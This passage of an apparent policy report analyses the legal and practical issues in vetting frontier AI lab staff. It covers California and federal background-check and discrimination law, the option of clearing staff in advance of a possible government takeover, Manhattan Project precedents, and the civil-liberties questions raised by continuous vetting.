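Repeated checks are also harder in California. According to a 2019 bill recorded by LegiPlex, a legislative database, the state's rules on disclosure and consent differ somewhat from federal rules. A lab that wants a firm to recheck its staff every year may need a new disclosure and signature each time.

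Both acts relax these rules for people who already work at the lab. Under federal law, a lab can use an outside investigator without warning employees if it suspects misconduct or wants to check whether they are following its written policies. FTC staff think this exception does not cover job applicants, according to an FTC explanation reposted by the privacy blogger Dissent (2015) in *Background checks*. If the lab then acts against an employee, it must give her a summary of the findings but can keep its sources secret, according to FindLaw's *Recent Amendments to the Fair Credit Reporting Act*.

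California's exception to the notice requirement applies only when the employer suspects wrongdoing. Under both federal and California law, a lab could have a firm investigate an engineer without notice if its logs showed her copying files she had no reason to use. Federal law would probably also let the lab have a firm check, without notice, whether all its engineers had declared their foreign income, but California law would not.

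### Does the California act block counterintelligence checks?

In *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, Tom Lyons (2026) argued that the California act in effect stops companies from checking staff for foreign influence. Lyons is a former CIA officer and co-founder of the 2430 Group, which helps companies and universities defend themselves against economic espionage. His main objection was that candidates get a copy, because a counterintelligence assessment is "not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". He wants Congress to override the act and give companies federal authority to run these checks.

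Lyons has a point about real foreign agents, who would benefit from knowing in advance what an investigator planned to look at and might learn from the report which parts of a cover story had failed. But the act does not forbid the check, and FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* shows that a firm need not reveal sources it used only for the report, unless the candidate sues and obtains them through the court.

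Overriding the California act would also not achieve what Lyons wants, because the federal act, which he did not propose changing, separately requires the lab to give a candidate the report before rejecting them. Under his plan, candidates would no longer get a detailed description of the investigation, and those who pass would no longer get a copy of the report, but a suspected agent would still see it.

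Legislators created the right to a copy because reports about people are often wrong. California legislators were especially worried about identity theft, which can leave a victim with a stranger's criminal record. They wrote in the act's opening section, reproduced by FindLaw, that people are best protected if they automatically get copies of reports about them. The CFPB, the federal consumer-finance regulator, has found that the two most common complaints about reporting companies are about inaccurate information and failures to investigate it.

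Security checks are prone to the same mistakes. In 2011 a California car dealer refused to sell a car to Sergio Ramirez because a credit report flagged him as a possible match for a name on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The credit bureau, TransUnion, had compared only first and last names, and more than 8,000 people had similar alerts in their files. A search for Chinese researchers' names could easily go wrong the same way, because many Chinese people share a few surnames and the same name can have several English spellings.

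Under the provision published by Counsel Stack, a California candidate who finds such a mistake can make the firm reinvestigate it for free within 30 days and delete whatever it cannot verify. She needs to see the report to dispute it. Most people a check flags are likely to be innocent, so removing this right would probably hurt many more honest candidates than foreign agents.

### What a lab can find out by itself

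Most of the California act doesn't apply to a lab that vets candidates itself, because the act's definitions, as published by FindLaw, cover firms that report to third parties for a fee. The lab's own counterintelligence team can therefore call references, read a candidate's published papers and look up who owns her previous employers. Lyons's objection is much weaker for companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which have hired from the intelligence agencies, than for a small lab that needs an outside firm.

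Public records are an exception. If the team finds an arrest, a conviction, a lawsuit or a tax lien, the lab must give the candidate a copy of the record within seven days unless she has waived her right to one. According to FindLaw, a candidate who waived that right still gets a copy if the lab acts against her because of the record.

The lab may also have to disclose its other notes. Since 2023 the California Consumer Privacy Act has covered employees and job applicants, who can ask what information a company holds about them and have it corrected or deleted. SB 923, a bill from the 2026 session, extends the right of deletion to information a company got from other people, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). A rejected candidate could use these rights to ask for her counterintelligence file. The lab could probably refuse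 to disclose or delete some of it under exceptions for security and legal claims.

Other state laws limit what the lab can ask:

- **Convictions.** Under the Fair Chance Act, a lab may not ask about them until it has made a conditional offer. If it then wants to withdraw the offer, it must consider how the offence relates to the job, explain its preliminary decision in writing and give the candidate at least five business days to respond.
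- **Debts.** Justia's *2017 California Code* (2017) shows that an employer may use a credit report only for certain jobs. One exception covers access to trade secrets, so a job handling model weights would probably qualify. The candidate must receive written notice of the exception the lab relies on, under Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1785.20.5*.
- **Politics.** An employer may not control its employees' political activities or affiliations, and the state's courts have applied this to applicants. A lab can ask whether a candidate takes money or instructions from a foreign government, but it would be much riskier to ask what she thinks about Taiwan. Membership of the Chinese Communist Party is a hard case, because it is a political affiliation as well as a tie to a foreign state.
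- **Personal accounts.** A lab may read public posts, but it generally may not ask for access to someone's personal social media unless it is investigating misconduct. Harris and Harris's plan to review employees' own phones would be difficult to carry out in California.

Most private employers cannot give candidates lie detector tests, even with their consent. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 forbids these employers to require or even request one. A company may do so while investigating a specific loss, such as industrial espionage, if it reasonably suspects an employee who had access. It cannot dismiss the employee on the test result alone.

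The act's national-security exemptions cover tests that the federal government gives, mainly to people who work for defence and intelligence contractors. One exemption covers any employee of a Defense Department contractor when the test serves a counterintelligence purpose. Read literally, it would let the government test an engineer at a lab with a Pentagon contract even if she worked only on its commercial model. The lab still could not run the test itself, and California law bars private employers from making a job depend on one.

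Labs that use software to detect insider threats also have to follow new rules on automated decisions. On September 30, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, which bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision with relevant supporting information, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). A lab whose software flagged an engineer's downloads would need someone to examine them before dismissing her. Human review is sensible practice anyway, and David Cattler, a former head of DCSA, told Marine Corps Times that automated vetting tools should help human analysts judge context and intent.

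Another new law, AB 1883, bans AI surveillance tools that infer workers' emotions, which would probably rule out software marketed as detecting disloyalty from their voice or face. The law exempts industries subject to federal law or contracts, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *California Passes New AI Regulations for the Workplace* (2026), so a lab with Pentagon contracts might argue that it is exempt.

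### Ancestry, citizenship and family abroad

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, which includes the country a person's family came from. California's Fair Employment and Housing Act also forbids discrimination by ancestry. A lab would break both laws if it deliberately treated Chinese-born staff worse than others. It might also break them with a neutral rule that excluded people of one origin far more often than others, unless it could show that the job required the rule. President Trump told federal agencies in 2025 to give cases about neutral rules low priority, but employees can still sue.

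A separate federal law, section 1324b of title 8 of the U.S. Code, protects citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and many permanent residents from citizenship discrimination in hiring and firing. It does not protect people on temporary work visas, although Title VII still protects them from national origin discrimination. An employer may insist on citizenship if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it.

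Deemed-export rules rarely give a lab that excuse for the people section 1324b protects, because the rules treat permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum much like citizens. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that it had discouraged refugees and people granted asylum from applying and wrongly told them that export law barred it from hiring them. The department dropped the case in 2025, so no court decided whether SpaceX had broken the law.

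Section 1324b creates a serious problem for RAND's idea of voluntary clearances. Only citizens can get a clearance, so a lab that chose to require one for a commercial job would turn away permanent residents when no law required it to. The government's agreement to process the applications would not create such a legal requirement.

Title VII's national-security exception lets an employer reject someone who fails a security requirement for the job, but only if the requirement comes from a security programme under a federal statute or executive order. California has a similar exception for government security regulations. A lab's own policy doesn't qualify under either exception, and the vetting help offered in the June memorandum probably doesn't either, since labs are free to decline it.

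The safest approach is to judge people by what they do. Just Security points to an arms-export rule under which nationality alone does not bar someone from receiving defence technology, and companies can instead screen for substantive contacts with certain countries. The rule was written mainly for foreign companies, so a US lab could not use it as a defence in a discrimination case, but it shows that the government accepts such screening for sensitive work. Lyons told senators that their laws should target the Chinese state and not Chinese people, who are often that state's first victims.

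### An example: a researcher with parents in Shanghai

Suppose a lab wants to hire a researcher for the small team that can copy its model weights. She was born in Shanghai, recently became a US permanent resident, and has parents and a brother in China. The table shows what the lab could do. Every check would also need an ordinary privacy notice.

| Step | Is it lawful? | Extra notice or consent | Risk of a discrimination claim |
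|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm her identity in person | Yes | None | Low, unless the lab demands extra immigration papers only from her |
| Ask about foreign income, outside jobs and attempts to recruit her | Yes | None | Low if every candidate for the team answers |
| Ask where her close relatives live | Probably | None | Moderate, depending on how the lab uses the answer |
| Have the lab's own team call references | Yes | None | Low if it does so for everyone |
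| Hire a firm to investigate her foreign ties | Yes | Written disclosure, consent and a copy | High if the lab does this only for people born in China |
| Check her convictions | Yes, after a conditional offer | Consent if a firm does it; copies of the records | Low to moderate |
| Order a credit report | Probably, because of the trade secrets | Written notice and consent | Low if the lab does so for everyone |
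| Ask her to take a lie-detector test | No | Consent makes no difference | High if the lab asks only her |
| Reject her because her family lives in China | Probably not | Consent makes no difference | Very high |
| Require two people to be present whenever anyone handles the weights | Yes | None | Low |

The question about relatives is the most difficult. China puts pressure on people through their families, so the answer is relevant to security. But a rule barring people with close relatives in China would exclude most people who grew up there and very few others. The lab would have to show that it could not protect the weights in a less discriminatory way, which would be hard if its own rules already required two people to be present.

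Now suppose she tells the lab that an official recently visited her parents and asked about her work. The lab can reasonably respond to that specific event, for example by delaying her access, asking the FBI for advice or starting her on a project that doesn't involve the weights. It should treat an American-born engineer the same way if an official visited his relatives in Moscow, because a court would look closely at how the lab had handled similar cases.

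Keeping a transferred employee's pay the same would reduce the legal risk but not eliminate it. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an employee can challenge a discriminatory transfer that caused her some harm, even if the harm was not significant. Losing access to a lab's most important work could well count as such harm.

If she were a Chinese citizen on a work visa, the lab might have to keep her off some work until it got a deemed-export licence. Such a legal requirement is a much stronger defence than a general worry about China, but it would not justify keeping her off work that needs no licence.

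### When the government does the checking

Khawam and Schnabel's idea of sending the lab only a recommendation would mostly avoid the problem Lyons described, because the lab would have no counterintelligence report to give the candidate.

A government-run check would probably also avoid most of the reporting rules. The California act excludes government agencies whose records are mainly for law enforcement, which should cover the FBI. DCSA fits that description less well, but the act covers only checks done for a fee, so a free check would fall outside it. If labs paid DCSA for each check, the case for exemption would be weaker, although states generally cannot regulate federal agencies. A private contractor that investigated candidates and reported directly to the lab would probably have to follow both acts.

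The agency might still need the candidate's consent to use commercial records. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1786.12* lets a screening firm release a report if the candidate instructs it to in writing. Without those instructions or another permitted reason, the firm can give a government agency little more than her name, addresses and employers, according to FindLaw.

Under this model, an innocent candidate loses her best chance to correct a mistake. The federal government does not always demand that much secrecy even for its own clearances. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an agency investigating someone's access to classified information may act against her without first showing her the consumer report it used if, for example, disclosure would compromise classified information. According to the text on GovInfo, the agency must still give her a copy when the investigation ends, with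 any classified parts removed. An engineer who handles no classified information should arguably get at least as much disclosure.

### Can a lab dismiss someone without knowing why?

Most private employees in California work "at will", which means the employer can dismiss them for any reason that is not illegal. A lab that honestly followed an agency's recommendation would usually be within its rights, even if the agency refused to explain it.

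This also weakens another of Lyons's arguments. He wants Congress to make it a crime to take money from designated foreign recruitment programmes, partly so that companies can dismiss staff who join them. A California lab can already forbid undisclosed outside income in its employment contracts and dismiss people who break the rule.

An engineer would have a stronger case if her contract allowed dismissal only for good cause. In *Cotran v. Rollins Hudig Hall* (1998), the California Supreme Court said that an employer under such a contract must reach a reasoned conclusion after an adequate investigation in which the employee is told of the claimed misconduct and can respond. A lab that had seen only the word "restrict" could not show that it met this standard.

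She could also claim discrimination. The lab would have to give a legitimate reason for its decision, and it could say it had trusted a federal agency. Under *Guz v. Bechtel* (2000), another California Supreme Court case, an honest reason unrelated to prejudice need not be wise or correct. But if the agency had issued warnings about 20 of the lab's employees, and 18 of them had relatives in China, a jury would want an explanation that the lab could not give. The government might refuse to release its files, which could leave both the engineer and the lab without the evidence they needed. *Egan* would be an uncertain defence, because a recommendation about a commercial job is not a clearance decision.

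SB 947 could also cause difficulty if the recommendation came mainly from automated name-matching. It is unclear whether the law would treat a government system as one that the lab relied on. If it did, someone at the lab would have to corroborate the result before dismissing the employee, which would require information that the agency had deliberately withheld from the lab.

If a recommendation comes without an explanation, a lab would therefore be wise to restrict access while it makes its own enquiries. It should also ask the agency for a reason it can share, even one as short as "undeclared foreign income". Dismissal should rarely be necessary, because most engineers can do useful work without being able to copy the weights.

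### What a federal override should change

Khawam and Schnabel want federal law to override only state procedures, and only for sensitive AI roles. Lyons would go much further, requiring counterintelligence assessments for every federal contractor and grant recipient, most of whom have nothing to do with frontier AI, and giving technology companies in general the power to check their employees.

Even the narrow version would require Congress to amend the federal act's rule on copies. It could borrow the rule for investigations of current employees, which provides a summary and protects the sources. The candidate might learn that the lab was worried about a consulting agreement with a Chinese company, and could then explain that it had ended years ago, but she would not learn who had told the investigator about it. Unlike current employees, she should get the summary before the decision, when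 her explanation could still change it.

Overriding these procedures would leave the discrimination laws in place, as it should. A statute that required vetting would protect labs much more than one that only permitted it, because several of the exceptions depend on a legal requirement. Title VII's security exception could apply to someone who failed the government's check, and section 1324b would allow a citizenship rule if the statute required one. The Fair Chance Act exempts jobs for which the law requires a criminal check, and California's limits on credit reports have a similar exemption. None of these exceptions would apply under a voluntary scheme, so a lab that joined one would bear most of the legal risk each time it rejected someone.

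## Can staff be cleared in advance of nationalisation or classification?

Under current rules, an agency could probably clear a few dozen lab employees in advance if it gave them real government work or named roles in an emergency plan. It could not clear several hundred just because the government might take over their lab.

The case for clearing them early runs as follows:

1. The government may one day take over a frontier lab or classify its most important work.
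2. From that day, only people with clearances could do the work, so the lab would lose many of its experts just when the government needed them most.
3. Clearing someone takes months, and hurry makes mistakes more likely.
4. The government should therefore start now.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, did much to popularise the idea of a takeover in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the government would have some kind of project to build superhuman AI, and that a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He wanted them to have extreme vetting and clearances, and thought only the government could impose this vetting or threaten leakers with prison. But he said little about how the researchers would get their clearances in time.

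Harris and Harris took up that problem a year later in their plan for a national superintelligence project. They proposed replacing the slow Top Secret process with a faster private one, which might reduce the need to start clearing staff early.

LawAI makes the fullest argument for clearing people in advance, although its proposal is for experts who would help the government during an AI emergency, such as the theft of a frontier model. Because even the faster ways of hiring these experts take three to six months, LawAI wants agencies to recruit and clear them ahead of time, then keep them in "zero-hour" status, in which they continue their ordinary jobs until the government calls. Some might never need a classified document, but LawAI would clear them anyway because nobody can predict what a crisis will involve. Clearing lab staff before a government takeover would likewise mean clearing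 people without knowing whether they will need classified access.

### Would a takeover really lock people out?

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that experts disagree about how likely a government takeover of AI labs is. She suggests that the President might come close to nationalisation without a formal seizure by using the Defense Production Act to make companies accept government contracts and to control the supply of computing power. She adds that the legal feasibility of this is contested. By early December 2026 the government had not taken over any lab, though it had persuaded several to pause research on breaking encryption.

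Classification also wouldn't necessarily lock out uncleared staff, because the government would usually choose when it took effect. Officials could leave the weights unclassified for six months while investigators vetted the staff, starting with those the lab most needed. If the takeover came through a contract, the negotiations would provide some of that time. And if the lab still owned its weights, the government might have no power to classify them.

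A sudden crisis would leave less time for vetting. If a foreign state stole a model, the government might want the lab's engineers to study classified intelligence about the theft that night. Executive Order 13526 lets an agency head disclose classified information to people who are not otherwise eligible for it when this is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. Agencies must keep the amount of information and the number of recipients to a minimum. This exception might cover ten engineers for a week, but it would be poorly suited to running a lab over the long term.

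So the lockout seems a serious risk mainly when a crisis forces the government to classify a lot of work quickly. An orderly takeover would cause delays, but officials could plan around most of them.

### The rules against surplus clearances

Executive Order 12968 generally allows an agency to request or grant eligibility only on the basis of "a demonstrated, foreseeable need for access". It also prohibits eligibility "in excess of actual requirements". Part 117 similarly bars companies from requesting clearances to build up a reserve of cleared employees. A lab with one classified contract therefore can't use it to clear everyone who might be useful later.

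The rules have a sensible purpose, because each clearance costs money to grant and maintain, and each cleared person is one more who could be given secrets and leak them.

An unused clearance also expires. According to LawAI, a contractor's employee keeps hers only while she stays with the cleared company and can reasonably be expected to need access. If she goes more than 24 months without access, she needs a new one, so an engineer cleared in 2027 might have to be cleared again for a takeover in 2030. The second clearance may come faster than the first, but it could still cause delays in a crisis.

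### Could "foreseeable" cover a contingency?

The word "foreseeable" must allow for some uncertainty, or the order would have required a present need. The government already accepts uncertainty in other cases, such as when a company has staff cleared to read classified documents while it bids for a contract it may well lose.

But a bid involves particular documents, at a known classification level, that particular people have to read by a certain date. Nobody can give those details for the nationalisation of a lab. Officials have not decided what they would classify, and an engineer who is essential today may have moved to another project by then. She might need clearance, but no one has shown that she will.

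An agency could make the need for access more concrete with a signed emergency plan. If the plan gave an engineer the job of helping the NSA trace stolen weights, and relied on classified intelligence, she would have a foreseeable need for access even if the theft never happened. The same reasoning could cover perhaps 20 or 30 people at each lab, but it would become a pretext if the plan listed 500 engineers with vague duties.

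Staff's current work is a safer basis for clearing them than any plan to nationalise the lab or classify its work. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes an arrangement between the NSA and Anthropic in which cleared AI specialists help to evaluate and strengthen commercial frontier models for national-security use. People doing such work need classified information now, so they could be cleared in the ordinary way, and the government would already have some cleared experts if it later took over more of the lab's work. This approach would favour staff who test models over those who train them.

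The President could also change the rule by amending Executive Order 12968 on his own, for instance to allow clearances for a defined list of AI roles. The Defense Department could then revise Part 117. Even without an amendment, a court would be unlikely to stop an agency that read "foreseeable" broadly, because the order governs the internal management of the executive branch and gives outsiders no right to enforce it. In practice, the limits would be an agency's budget, its inspector general, and the need for some agency to act as sponsor.

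### The reserve of outside experts

President Trump has already ordered something like LawAI's standby force. In section 5(b) of the June White House memorandum, he told the director of the Office of Personnel Management to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve within 120 days. Its members would come from outside the government and support federal work on AI and national security as needed. The director was to coordinate with the Secretary of Homeland Security.

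Section 5(b) does not mention clearances. It is also easy to satisfy, since a few planning meetings would count as initiating efforts. Small Wars Journal called the reserve novel and untested, and listed the time clearances take among its practical problems.

More details emerged on December 1, when the Office of Personnel Management briefly published a draft recruitment page at scout.gov. *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (Wolfram, 2026) summarises a report by The Washington Sun, which obtained screenshots. Volunteers would keep their jobs at technology companies and advise the Defense Department during emergencies. They would have to be US citizens with security clearances. A spokesperson confirmed that staff had published the draft by mistake.

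The condition about clearances is ambiguous. If applicants must already hold a clearance, the reserve would clear nobody new and would miss most frontier lab staff. If they only have to obtain one after acceptance, the reserve could become the first official programme to clear AI experts for a contingency. Wolfram's summary is second-hand and the page was a draft, so the final rules may differ.

A clearance through the reserve would be easier to justify than one based on a possible takeover, because members would have a defined role in government. They would probably be special government employees, a status for people an agency expects to work no more than 130 days a year. LawAI explains that such employees may keep their salaries from outside employers, which would make the reserve far more attractive to lab staff.

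But the reserve would not prepare a lab very well for its own nationalisation. Federal criminal law generally bars special government employees from working, without a waiver, on specific matters that directly affect their own or their employer's finances. The officials Wolfram quotes also said volunteers would never advise on matters tied to their employers. An OpenAI engineer could therefore help with a crisis at Google, but not with the model she knows best. If the government later took over OpenAI, her clearance might still save time, although LawAI found that agencies can take weeks or months to accept another agency's clearance.

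### How much time would advance clearance save?

LawAI's figures from November 2025 are a rough guide to how long clearance takes. A Secret clearance takes several months. A Top Secret clearance with access to sensitive compartmented information (intelligence handled under extra restrictions) takes at least six months and often a year or more. A temporary (interim) clearance can save several months. A new Top Secret clearance costs the agency more than $5,000.

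Suppose that a lab has 500 people working on its frontier models and the government classifies all their work overnight. Assume that 300 are US citizens, that a full clearance takes nine months, that everyone eventually passes, and that nobody does useful work while waiting. With interim clearances, 240 of the citizens start after three months and the other 60 wait the full nine. If the lab had instead cleared its citizens in advance and replaced 15 per cent of them each year, about 34 recent hires would still be waiting when the work was classified.

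| Approach | Working time lost by citizens | Cost if the need comes after five years | Cost if it never comes | Non-citizens locked out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start on the day of need | 2,700 person-months | $1.5 million | Nothing | 200 |
| Start on the day, with interim clearances | 1,260 person-months | $1.5 million | Nothing | 200 |
| Clear everyone in advance | About 150 person-months | $2.6 million | $2.6 million | 200 |

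Advance clearance would save about 1,100 person-months compared with interim clearances. If a year of a frontier researcher's time is worth $1 million, the saving is worth roughly $92 million, and advance clearance would be worth paying for if the chance of a takeover within five years were above about 3 per cent. The estimate leaves out continuous vetting and the hours staff spend on forms and interviews, but these would have to be very expensive to change the result.

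The benefit depends much more on how sudden the takeover is. If officials gave nine months' notice, they could clear the same people for $1.5 million and lose almost no time. People waiting for a clearance could also do some unclassified work, and the government could process their applications first. But LawAI warns that some agencies restrict people with interim clearances so heavily that they can do little of the job.

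The wait may also be getting shorter. In June 2026 a DCSA official said that AI was taking background checks from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). The official described software that makes many small decisions and then brings them to a human. That probably applies to parts of the process rather than a complete Top Secret investigation, which still involves interviews. Three months earlier, companies had complained that decisions were taking longer. But if a full clearance eventually took one month, waiting to start until clearances were needed would mean 300 person-months of waiting, and there would be little reason to clear anyone early.

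The last column of the table weakens the case for the plan most, because clearing people sooner does not help the 200 non-citizens. They would need limited access authorizations, US citizenship or a change in the rules.

### The Manhattan Project

The United States built the first atomic bombs through the Manhattan Project, a secret weapons project built around civilian scientists. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), the project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, and the FBI rigorously checked every one of them for a criminal history or links to rival governments.

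University physicists had been studying the possibility of an atomic bomb for years before the US Army took over the work in 1942, so the Army's security officers were often investigating people who already knew the secrets. If they had refused to clear such a scientist, the project would have lost his skills and he would still have known the secrets. A government that nationalised an AI lab would face the same difficulty with the lab's existing staff.

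J. Robert Oppenheimer is the best example. By the summer of 1943 he was running the laboratory at Los Alamos, but Army security officers did not want to clear him because of his communist friends and relatives. On July 20, General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, called him absolutely essential and ordered them to clear him without delay, "irrespective of the information which you have concerning Mr. Oppenheimer".

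Groves had little choice by then, as supporters of advance clearance can fairly point out. If the Army had settled the matter before giving Oppenheimer the laboratory, it could have considered other candidates or agreed on safeguards. But the investigators had found the worrying facts before Groves decided. He overruled them because he needed Oppenheimer, and he might have done the same a year earlier. His decision looks right in hindsight, since Oppenheimer led the laboratory to success and no good evidence has shown he was a spy. The government revoked Oppenheimer's clearance in 1954, then voided that decision in 2022 because the process had been flawed.

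The case of Klaus Fuchs is harder to reconcile with the idea that more time would solve the problem. Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain, joined the British bomb project in 1941 and soon began passing secrets to the Soviet Union. He came to America with a British team in late 1943 and reached Los Alamos the next year. The Americans relied on British assurances about him and did not investigate thoroughly themselves.

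Haste was part of the reason, because both countries badly needed physicists. But MI5, Britain's security service, had received reports that Fuchs was a communist and had considered his case several times. It reviewed him again after the war and still let him continue secret work. He confessed only in 1950, after American codebreakers had found traces of him in Soviet messages. His case suggests that an early investigation helps only if officials are willing to act on it, and that one government should be careful about relying on another's vetting.

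A thorough early check would probably have missed Theodore Hall as well. He was 18 when he arrived at Los Alamos in January 1944, with very little past to investigate. He approached the Soviets that autumn, after he had been approved.

The Manhattan Project treated foreigners in almost the opposite way to today's rules. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he led the team that started the first nuclear reactor in December 1942, while the United States was at war with Italy. Today he could have received only a limited access authorization. The project also admitted Fuchs. A strict citizenship rule would have excluded both men, but it is hard to believe that the project would have gone better without its foreign scientists.

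### What could go wrong

Advance clearance might make nationalisation more likely. A takeover is less attractive to officials if half the staff would be unable to work the next morning. Clearing those people in advance and learning what each of them does would remove one of the main practical obstacles. Lab executives who oppose nationalisation might therefore refuse to put staff forward, even if they wanted help against spies.

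This effect is plausible but probably small. Whether the government takes over a lab probably depends mostly on the danger it sees, its legal powers and the politics at the time. Preparation could make a full takeover less likely, because an agency that can share secrets with cleared staff at a private lab has less reason to take the lab over. A rule that clearance lists may be used only for defined emergencies would help, though a later president could change it.

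Many people worry more about the effect on a lab's foreign staff, which would begin at once. Even before clearances were needed, they would be a sign of who had a future at the lab if the government stepped in. Managers might start giving the most important projects to cleared citizens to avoid disruption later. A talented researcher from India or China could reasonably respond by joining a lab in another country. AI Frontiers cites a count in which nearly half of top-tier AI researchers were originally from China, judging by where they earned their first degree.

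The split would happen anyway if the government classified the work, but a lab could prepare for it early without clearing anyone. It could make sure that someone who would keep access understands each essential system, and it could help long-serving staff apply for citizenship.

Some citizens would also be unwilling to apply. LawAI points out that drug use is more common in Silicon Valley than among the usual applicants for clearance, and that agencies treat it inconsistently, with some tolerating almost none and others ignoring use from several years ago. Applying early would leave time to seek a waiver. But even if no takeover ever comes, an engineer who is refused a clearance she didn't need might find that the refusal counts against her when she applies for a job that requires one.

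Cost is the weakest objection to clearing staff in advance. A few million dollars is very little next to what a frontier lab spends, and the cleared staff might also be useful for other government work.

### Preparing the files without deciding

A lab could avoid several of these problems by only collecting the necessary information. Each engineer would fill in a form like the SL5 Task Force's "Private SF-86" and update it once a year. If the government later needed her, she could complete the official form in an afternoon.

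This needs no sponsor and no change in the law. Foreign staff could take part on the same terms as citizens, and doing so would speed up any request for a limited access authorization. It would not save much time, though, because most of the wait comes after the form is submitted. If it cut the nine-month wait to eight, the lab in the example would still lose 2,400 person-months.

Completing the background investigation early and leaving only the adjudication for later would save far more time than relying on interim clearances. If the investigation takes eight of the nine months, the loss falls to about 420 person-months. However, this approach costs nearly as much as full advance clearance, and an investigation becomes less reliable as it ages.

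DCSA would still need a lawful reason to investigate. The expert reserve could provide one, because the government might investigate even a reservist who gave only unclassified advice. If she then needed to see classified information in an emergency, an adjudicator could start from a recent file. This would help only the people in the reserve, and those who needed Top Secret access would require a deeper investigation.

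The files would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers, widely believed to be Chinese, had stolen background investigation records on 21.5 million people. A similar file on a frontier lab's staff would show which engineers had debts and whose parents lived within a foreign government's reach. It would be safer for each engineer to keep her own completed form, encrypted and offline, and for the lab to record only whether the form was up to date.

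## What are the civil-liberties objections?

The government used to reinvestigate people with security clearances every five or ten years and checked little in between. It has largely replaced those reinvestigations with continuous vetting, which most plans for AI labs would copy in some form. Lab staff would then be monitored for as long as they had access to the model weights, which raises harder civil-liberties questions than a single check at hiring.

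### How continuous vetting works

An engineer with a clearance at a defence company has signed a release, along with her SF-86, that lets the government search her records for as long as she remains eligible. DCSA enrols her on that basis. She could refuse, but she would lose the clearance. Since May 2026 she has also had to submit an updated questionnaire every five years, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site for government contractors. If she leaves and no other security office takes responsibility for her, her enrolment ends after DCSA's 45-day grace period.

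According to DCSA's *Continuous Vetting*, the agency searches criminal, terrorism and financial databases, credit files, foreign travel records and public records. The FBI also keeps the vetted person's fingerprints and reports any change in their criminal record in real time, a service that DCSA has been extending to company employees. The automated checks did not include social media in 2020, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2020), though investigators could read public posts during a background investigation. This may have changed in the six years since.

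Suppose police in another state arrest her for drunk driving. DCSA receives an alert, and its staff check whether the record is hers and whether it matters. Many alerts about criminal records go no further, according to ClearanceJobs' *Rap Back Notification in DISS and Your Clearance* (2026). If this one goes further, investigators gather the facts and an adjudicator decides whether to uphold, suspend or revoke her clearance. DCSA may also work with her on the underlying problem and let her keep her clearance.

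By June 2026 the government had enrolled 78 per cent of the people it vets, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council, a group of senior officials who oversee vetting, wants to enrol everyone by September 2028. About 948,000 of those enrolled work for private companies, ExecutiveGov reported in September.

In late 2025, every 100 people enrolled produced about 1.13 new actionable alerts a quarter, according to *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, an article on a recruitment site. At that rate, a lab with 1,000 enrolled engineers would see about 45 a year, though it might see fewer because well-paid engineers may have fewer money problems than the average enrollee. DHS reported more than 500,000 alerts in one quarter, so it probably counts them far more loosely. DHS rated 92 per cent of them low risk and took an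 average of 13 days to review each one.

The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) shows that the number of serious alerts waiting for an investigation at DCSA rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter. This backlog could leave the people concerned under suspicion for months.

### What changes at a private lab

The executive order behind continuous vetting covers people who work for the executive branch or on its behalf. According to the definition ODNI quotes, it also covers anyone who "otherwise interacts with the executive branch such that the individual must undergo vetting". That clause applies only to people who must already undergo vetting, and no current rule requires that of an engineer who trains a commercial model. This would remain true even though an agency could argue that a lab's partnership with the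 NSA counts as an interaction.

A frontier AI researcher's consent to vetting would be less voluntary than a government worker's. A civil servant who dislikes the checks can move to a private employer that doesn't require them. A frontier researcher has only a handful of possible employers, and if they all joined the same scheme, she could refuse only by leaving the field. Continuous vetting would also add information about her debts, travel and arrests to what the lab already sees on its network, and some of that information might reach a manager who has no written criteria for judging it.

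Civil-liberties groups have said little about such vetting so far. The privacy group EPIC criticised the June memorandum on AI and national security in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). It objected that President Trump had scrapped a Biden-era framework of prohibited and restricted uses of AI without replacing it, and that the memorandum referred to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens" when the Constitution protects noncitizens too. The second objection matters for labs with many foreign staff, but EPIC did not mention the offer of help with vetting. The EFF's complaint about the June export controls concerned retaliation against Anthropic as a company.

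Neither group, nor the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), appears to have taken a public position on vetting AI lab staff or on the NSA's draft rule, which Reuters revealed only in December. All three have argued against vetting other private workers, and the court cases they joined are a fair guide to what they might say.

### Privacy

The closest case involved scientists who, like most lab staff, did no classified work. NASA owns the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, but the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) runs it and employs everyone there. In 2007 NASA began requiring a background check for entry, and managers warned staff that Caltech would dismiss anyone who did not complete it. Twenty-eight employees sued. Many had worked there for decades, and one had helped plan the trajectories of the Apollo Moon landings. The government had never investigated any of them.

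In *National Aeronautics and Space Administration v. Nelson* (2011), scientists objected to a question about treatment or counselling for recent drug use, and to a form that asked their references and former landlords for any "adverse information" about matters such as their finances, mental stability and general behaviour. An appeals court thought both were probably unconstitutional, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the scientists without dissent.

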